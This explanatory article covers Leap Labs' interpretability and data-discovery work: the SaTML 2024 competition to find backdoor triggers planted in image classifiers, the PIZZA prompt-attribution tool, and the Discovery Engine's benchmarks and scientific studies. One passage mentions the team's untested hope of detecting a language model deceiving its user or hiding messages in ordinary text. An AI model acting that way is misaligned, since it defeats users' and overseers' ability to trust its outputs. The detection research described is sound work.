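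*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of two challenges. In one, entrants made pictures or captions to help members of the public pick out twelve triggers from multiple-choice lists, and Yun's team set a new record. In the other, entrants had to identify four secret triggers themselves, and Tagade and Rumbelow got three.

| Secret trigger | Wrong answer it caused | How often it worked | Tagade and Rumbelow's guess |
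|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Carrot |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Christmas tree |

Two of the other four entries found all four triggers, one found three and one found only the spoon. Three out of four is a respectable score, especially as the guesses were free-form and the triggers were unrelated to the classes they affected. Their one wrong guess was fairly close. Oddly, they missed the trigger that worked most often but identified the chair, which worked least often.

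Tagade and Rumbelow had to change their method to get this result. A prototype shows whatever raises the class score most, which for "drum" is mainly drums. A planted carrot is a weaker signal, so it tends to disappear from the image. They therefore replaced the simple score with a measure based on the direction of the network's response, and added a term that rewarded variety among the images. They reported that ordinary features still tended to crowd out the triggers, which could make the method hard to use for finding triggers on a large scale.

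This is a significant limitation for safety work because a model's most worrying behaviour may be rare and unrelated to its normal task, and a method that favours the strongest features is likely to miss it. Casper and colleagues were more optimistic, suggesting that the method might suit uncommon features because it assumes so little about what an image should look like.

### PIZZA

Prototype Generation needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to outsiders. In 2024, Leap Labs released PIZZA ("Prompt Input Z? Zonal Attribution"), an open-source tool for language models that are closed in this way. It estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to the model's answer.

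Leap Labs' *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, the post that introduced PIZZA, points out that a model's explanation of its own answer is just another output, and may not reflect what caused the answer. PIZZA applies the approach of Rumbelow's early saliency maps to text. It removes or replaces part of the prompt and measures how much the probability or meaning of the answer changes.

In the post's example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and then John enters the room. GPT-3.5 was asked to say in one word what John thinks is in the box, and it answered incorrectly. PIZZA scored "apple" at 0.36 and the last word of the instruction to answer in one word at 0.31, but scored each piece of "pencils", the word that mattered most, at only 0.09. When the team changed the instruction, the model answered correctly. (The post compares the instruction with the box's "actual contents", but its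 numbers fit only if that means the label.) The fix supports the diagnosis, but this is a single example, and rewording a prompt can change an answer for many reasons.

Users can test every token in turn or use HiPe, Rumbelow's coarse-to-fine search from St Andrews. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, testing each token takes 1,000 runs, and testing whole words takes about 750. HiPe needs far fewer if only a small part of the prompt matters, but it could need 4,000 or more if every token matters and the threshold is badly chosen. Leap Labs had not measured which method was faster and invited others to do so.

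Accuracy was harder to check because nobody knows each word's true contribution. PIZZA also lacked access to the newer models' tokenizers, so it split prompts with GPT-2's, which the company acknowledged might hide important details.

The team hoped that unusual patterns of scores might reveal when a model was making things up, deceiving its user or hiding messages in ordinary text. These were research ideas they had not yet tested. By then, Leap Labs described its work as using interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data".

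## From explaining models to finding patterns in scientific data, 2025 to 2026

Leap Labs spent its first two years building tools to explain AI models. By spring 2025, it was using such tools mainly to study data. Its Discovery Engine trains models on a scientific dataset and then extracts the patterns they have learned. The company had called this kind of work a side quest in 2023.

On a company page online by May 2024, Leap Labs gave its mission as using interpretability to "fully, and safely, unlock the promise of AI". In her July 2025 essay, *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, Rumbelow called chatbots and video generation "magical" but wrote that "the real promise of AI is massively accelerated scientific discovery". The company was interested in "accessing superhuman pattern recognition for knowledge discovery". She had once wondered what her immune-cell network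 had learned from its data, and the engine would look for what could be learned from any dataset.

### How the Discovery Engine works

The engine takes a table of data, with a row for each patient, plant or measurement. The user picks one column, the target, to explain. Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine*, describe four stages:

1. Clean the data. The engine removes duplicates and outliers, fills in missing values and converts each column into a form that models can use.
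2. Train and choose a model. It tries many types, from collections of decision trees to neural networks, and uses data held back from training to catch models that have merely memorised their examples. It trains every model from scratch, so that no pattern can leak in from another dataset.
3. Extract patterns. A pattern is a set of conditions on some of the columns under which the target behaves unusually, for example by having a higher average.
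4. Write the report. This lists each pattern with its size, statistical evidence and novelty ranking. A language model then relates the patterns to published research.

The third stage combines several methods. *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization* (Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a study of plant roots, lists them. Some measure how much each column matters to the model. Others pick out typical rows, or generate prototypes like the ones Leap Labs had made for image networks. The stage also uses counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that would switch the model's output.

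The engine labels each pattern as a "discovery" or a "hypothesis". A discovery has strong support in the data, while a hypothesis is the model's prediction about conditions that the data doesn't cover well. Suppose a dataset covers plants given between 0 and 50 units of fertiliser. If the model indicates that plants given 30 to 40 units grow tallest, anyone can check the relevant rows, so this could count as a discovery. If it predicts that 60 units would work even better, that is a hypothesis, and someone has to test it by growing plants with that amount.

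In the abstract of its white paper, *The Discovery Engine* (2025), the company promises a full exploration of possible insights "free of bias and assumptions". Rumbelow was more careful in her essay, acknowledging that every model design has built-in biases, that data collection adds more, and that the method is "entirely reliant on data quality".

### Five published studies

For the benchmark, Foxabbott and colleagues, all at Leap Labs, took the data from five published machine learning studies and compared the engine's best models with the original ones. They report that the engine matched or exceeded earlier performance "in each case".

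| Study | Measure | Original | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Concrete strength | Typical error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs, average of 4 targets | R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone, average of 15 targets | R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

(R² is the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for.)

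The averages support the claim, but some individual results don't. The engine did slightly worse on two of the four climate targets, support for climate policy (0.44 against 0.46) and willingness to share information (0.73 against 0.74). It also did worse on one ozone target (0.24 against 0.32). The original models had a higher AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people with a condition above people without it, for hepatitis (0.990 against 0.977) and hearing loss (0.947 against 0.895).

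The climate average is also flawed. Foxabbott and colleagues describe the original 0.74 for sharing as 74% accuracy in their text but list it as an R² in their table, and an average of the two measures means little. Without the sharing target, the engine still leads by 0.403 to 0.377. The hearing-loss lead is too small to matter, since it would come to about six people even if the test had covered all 2,814 participants.

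The ozone result is the most convincing, because the engine did better on 14 of 15 targets, often by a wide margin. But more than a quarter of the average gain comes from one target, where R² rose from 0.12 to 0.61.

The concrete result looks the most impressive but is the hardest to accept. The original model's typical error was 3.26 megapascals (MPa), and the engine's figure is 0.28, less than a tenth of that. The benchmark's appendix repeats the 0.28 and adds a second error measure with a similar gap, 0.21 against 2.35, but it gives no unit for the engine's figures and no R² to check them against.

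A mismatch of units might explain this. In a later study, the engine rescaled its numerical inputs to a standard deviation of 1. If it did the same to concrete strength and nobody converted the result back, 0.28 would mean 0.28 standard deviations, and the engine would have beaten the original only if the strengths in the dataset had a standard deviation below about 11.6 MPa. This is a guess, and the later study seems to report its own errors in ordinary units, but a tenfold improvement on a published model needs to be explained more clearly than this one has been.

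The engine's main purpose is to find patterns, but the benchmark contains less evidence about these than about its predictive scores. Foxabbott and colleagues describe one or two patterns for each dataset, most of which agree with earlier research. One pattern is that concrete is weaker when it contains little blast furnace slag and has a particular ratio of aggregate to cement. Another is that middle-aged people with little lead in their blood are less likely to have hearing loss.

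The hepatitis pattern might be new. It involves AST and ALP, two substances measured in blood tests. People with ALP between 50 and 66 units per litre had a lower risk than average, but when their AST was also in the top 20%, the risk rose sharply. Earlier research had linked ALP to hepatitis C only above 120 units. The benchmark's statistical test doesn't show whether the combination matters, because it compares each group with the whole dataset, and people with high AST would stand out whatever their ALP. A better test would compare high-AST patients inside that ALP range with those outside it.

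The team completed the five analyses in a few hours and estimated that the original work had taken weeks or months. This saves a lot of time for anyone with a finished dataset, although the original researchers had also decided what to predict and which data to use.

### Wind over the sea

The engine's first meteorological study, *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery* (Foxabbott, Mckee-Reid and colleagues, 2025), looked for conditions in which a standard theory of wind near the surface fails. Two of its co-authors, Patrick Hawbecker and Sue Ellen Haupt, were from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR).

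Weather and climate models rely on Monin–Obukhov Similarity Theory to estimate how the air and the surface exchange heat and momentum. It gives the wind speed *u* at height *z* as:

*u*(*z*) = (*u*\* / κ) × [ln(*z* / *z*₀) − ψ(*z* / *L*)]

Here *u*\* reflects the drag at the surface, κ is a constant of about 0.4, and *z*₀ is the surface's roughness. The ψ term corrects for how strongly warm or cool air helps or hinders mixing, and is zero in neutral conditions. According to the theory, wind speed always increases with height in this layer, and heat flow stays roughly constant.

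The researchers had 81,036 ten-minute averages from buoys off California and Florida, most of which measured the wind at about 3 and 5 metres above the sea. In 19.8% of the observations, the wind was slower at the upper height. Large changes in heat flow between the two heights occurred in 9.2% of those observations, compared with 3.8% of the rest.

The engine trained 103 models for each of the two anomalies and produced around 20 discoveries for each. The first concerned wind blowing from land near the coast. The researchers then calculated how often wind speed fell with height at different distances:

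| Distance from land | Wind from the sea | Wind from land |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 km | 16.8% | 26.8% |
| 3–6 km | 13.8% | 21.9% |
| 6–12 km | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Over 12 km | 33.2% | 27.0% |

Wind from land clearly makes a difference within 12 km of the coast. However, the paper's figures contradict the claim in its abstract that the rates of both anomalies are highest near the shore in wind from land. The highest rate in the table is for wind from the sea, more than 12 km out. Large changes in heat flow were also most common more than 12 km out, though in wind from land.

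Foxabbott and colleagues proposed three mechanisms:

- Near the coast, air arriving from land has to adjust to a cooler, smoother surface, and forms a separate layer as it does so.
- Farther out, long waves moving faster than a light wind can push the air above them and create a jet close to the surface.
- Warm, moist air over colder water can form a stable layer that suppresses mixing, so that the flow of heat changes sharply with height.

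The evidence for the wave jets seems weaker than that for the coastal layers. The engine associated slower wind at 5 metres than at 3 metres with winds below 1.78 metres per second and with high "wave age", the speed of the waves divided by the speed of the wind. These conditions overlap, because light wind raises the wave age by definition. The study also counted any decrease in wind speed with height, however small. With a roughness of 0.1 millimetres, chosen here for illustration, the formula makes the wind at 5 metres only about 5% faster than at 3 metres in neutral conditions. In such light wind, that is less than 10 centimetres per second, so a small fluctuation or measurement error could make the 5-metre reading the lower one.

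Leap Labs described the study in much grander terms in a startup contest entry that was online by September 2025. The company wrote that it had "found strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption of the field", with "massive implications" for weather modelling. According to Summify's summary of Rumbelow's Latent Space interview, the engine found the theory invalid in a significant percentage of coastal "locations", but the 19.8% figure refers to observations, not locations.

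Meteorologists already knew that the theory could fail at sea. Foxabbott and colleagues cite reports from 2008 and 2020 of wind slowing with height, and all three mechanisms they propose come from a list of known exceptions in their paper's background section. The project that supplied the buoy data was meant to develop a replacement for the theory in coastal waters. Ortiz-Suslow, Kalogiros and colleagues had also examined how often the assumption of constant flux holds above waves, in *An Evaluation of the Constant Flux Layer in the Atmospheric Flow*.

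Foxabbott and colleagues write that the engine "surfaced evidence for existing hypotheses", that the implications for modelling remain open, and that other regions and seasons need testing. Their description is fair, and the result is useful. The study also documents a large number of failures and the conditions that accompany them, and suggests that models could flag those conditions as a warning.

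It is also a poor example of discovery without prior hypotheses. The researchers chose the two targets because the theory rules them out. They also built columns by hand for wave age, wind from land and distance to the coast, which is close to giving the engine the known explanations and testing which ones fit.

### Manganese and plant roots

The company's other main example comes from a plant study by Faizi and colleagues, a July 2025 preprint that Rumbelow co-authored. They measured more than 10,000 plants of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists use as a model species, and scored how each root system balanced short routes for water and nutrients against the resources needed to grow more root. The engine identified the plant's age, a mutant genotype and manganese supply as important to this balance. More manganese was associated with roots that favoured short routes over saving resources,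 an effect the team saw with no other nutrient.

The follow-up experiment didn't explain why. Two mutants, each with a defect in a gene that helps transport manganese, had the same balance as normal plants.

The contest entry describes this as a new combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures" and matters for crop yields. But the preprint treats the mutant genotype and manganese as separate factors, and the team varied manganese only in other plants. A shift towards transport also isn't necessarily an improvement, because the plant has to grow more root.

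### Rumbelow's distrust of the literature

Rumbelow's essay grew out of a talk at LongHack, a longevity event in London, and surveys the use of AI in science as of May 2025. Her main complaint is that most AI tools for science start from published papers, many of which are wrong or impossible to replicate. Peer review doesn't reliably filter these out, and measures such as citation counts don't guarantee that a paper is sound.

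Errors in the tools make this worse. Some systems extract facts from papers and link them into chains, such as "this compound reduces inflammation" and "inflammation causes this disease". Rumbelow puts the typical error rate at 10% per extraction. At that rate, a chain of four extractions would be correct only about 66% of the time, even if every paper were right. She also acknowledges that BenevolentAI used this approach to identify baricitinib, an existing drug that later reduced deaths from COVID.

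She was more worried about systems that automate research from hypothesis to finished paper, such as the AI Scientist from the company Sakana. Papers written by language models "look really legit, but often contain subtle errors", she said, and few readers can spot them at the frontier of a field. She imagined preprint servers filling with "extremely plausible but not-quite-true papers" until researchers could trust only their friends' work.

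She proposed learning from data wherever possible. She called language "a super lossy abstraction over reality" and argued that a model trained only on measurements can't repeat a mistake from the literature. She admired a robotic laboratory at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture about six times better than the one it started with, partly by trying acidity levels that chemists tend to skip. She also wanted scientists to fix the incentives behind bad papers, and thought there might still be a chance of superhuman science within our lifetimes.

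Data can mislead too. The engine also relies on the literature in one step, when it checks whether a pattern is new. This relies on papers less than treating them as fact would, because even a wrong paper can show that somebody has already had an idea.

### Does a pattern in a model exist in the world?

In the most serious reply to the essay, a LessWrong commenter doubted both that an interpretation reflects the model and that the model reflects the world. The commenter also disputed Rumbelow's suggestion that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah was the first to propose the approach, in 2015. The statistician Leo Breiman had discussed learning about nature from predictive models in 2001.

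The engine addresses the first doubt well by checking each proposed pattern against the data to see whether the target changes under those conditions. A faulty interpretation might miss patterns or suggest useless ones, but a false pattern would pass this check only by chance.

The engine searches a very large number of combinations, so meaningless patterns can pass a significance test by chance. Among 1,000 such patterns, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test. Another reader asked how Leap Labs dealt with this. In the 2025 studies, the engine checked patterns against the original dataset, including rows it had learned from. The sea-wind study reports a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰ that one of its differences arose by chance, but that figure is far too small because successive ten-minute readings from the same buoy are not independent.

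The second doubt, which is harder to answer, is that a pattern can be real in every row of a dataset and still not reveal a cause. Foxabbott and colleagues accept this in the sea-wind paper, calling the patterns "causal candidates" and saying that researchers should treat the engine's outputs as hypotheses that need physical validation. The manganese result is stronger evidence of a cause because the biologists controlled the manganese themselves.

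The commenter suggested several tests. One was to run the method on artificial data with known causes and see whether it recovers them. Another was to add fake columns that correlate with the target but can't have caused it, and see whether the method wrongly picks them out. The five benchmark datasets can't be used to check whether the method finds all the correct patterns, because nobody knows the full set. The competition with planted triggers had tested Tagade and Rumbelow's earlier method in this way, and we would learn more about the engine from a similar test than from another comparison of predictive scores.

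### Disco and Rumbelow's present role

The most recent evidence of Rumbelow's role is the contest entry, from September 2025 or earlier, which lists her as "Founder & CEO". It also lists Robbie McCorkell as chief technology officer and Zohreh Shams as chief scientific officer. The company then reported two novel discoveries, eleven scientific collaborations and talks about its first industry pilots. It planned to start with materials science and agricultural biology, the latter partly as a way into the pharmaceutical market.

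According to Summify's summary of the Latent Space interview, Rumbelow also described newly found markers that predict whether certain immune cells will react to a tumour. She argued that language models tend to hallucinate and overgeneralise when they analyse raw data on their own, but become much more capable with a tool like the engine.

That idea shapes the company's latest product, an online service that by May 2026 offered the engine to researchers and AI agents, with instructions in Leap Labs' *Disco*. Analyses are free if the user agrees to publish the results. Private analyses use credits, and users get ten free credits each month, with paid plans from $49. A job advert online by February 2026 still described Leap Labs as an "early-stage" startup.

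Disco does more than the 2025 papers did to check whether a pattern arose by chance. It tests each pattern on data held back from the search and corrects the results for the number of patterns tested. It also labels patterns as "novel" or "confirmatory", but private analyses skip this step unless the user turns on the language models.

Glama's *Disco*, a directory listing online by June 2026, advertises the service as "hypothesis-free". Under Leap Labs' instructions, however, users still have to use their judgement to choose the target and remove any column that merely restates it. Otherwise, in a database of drug side effects, for instance, Disco might report that deaths predict serious outcomes. Leap Labs calls removing these columns the most important step for getting meaningful results. It also tells AI agents always to run Disco before doing their own analysis.
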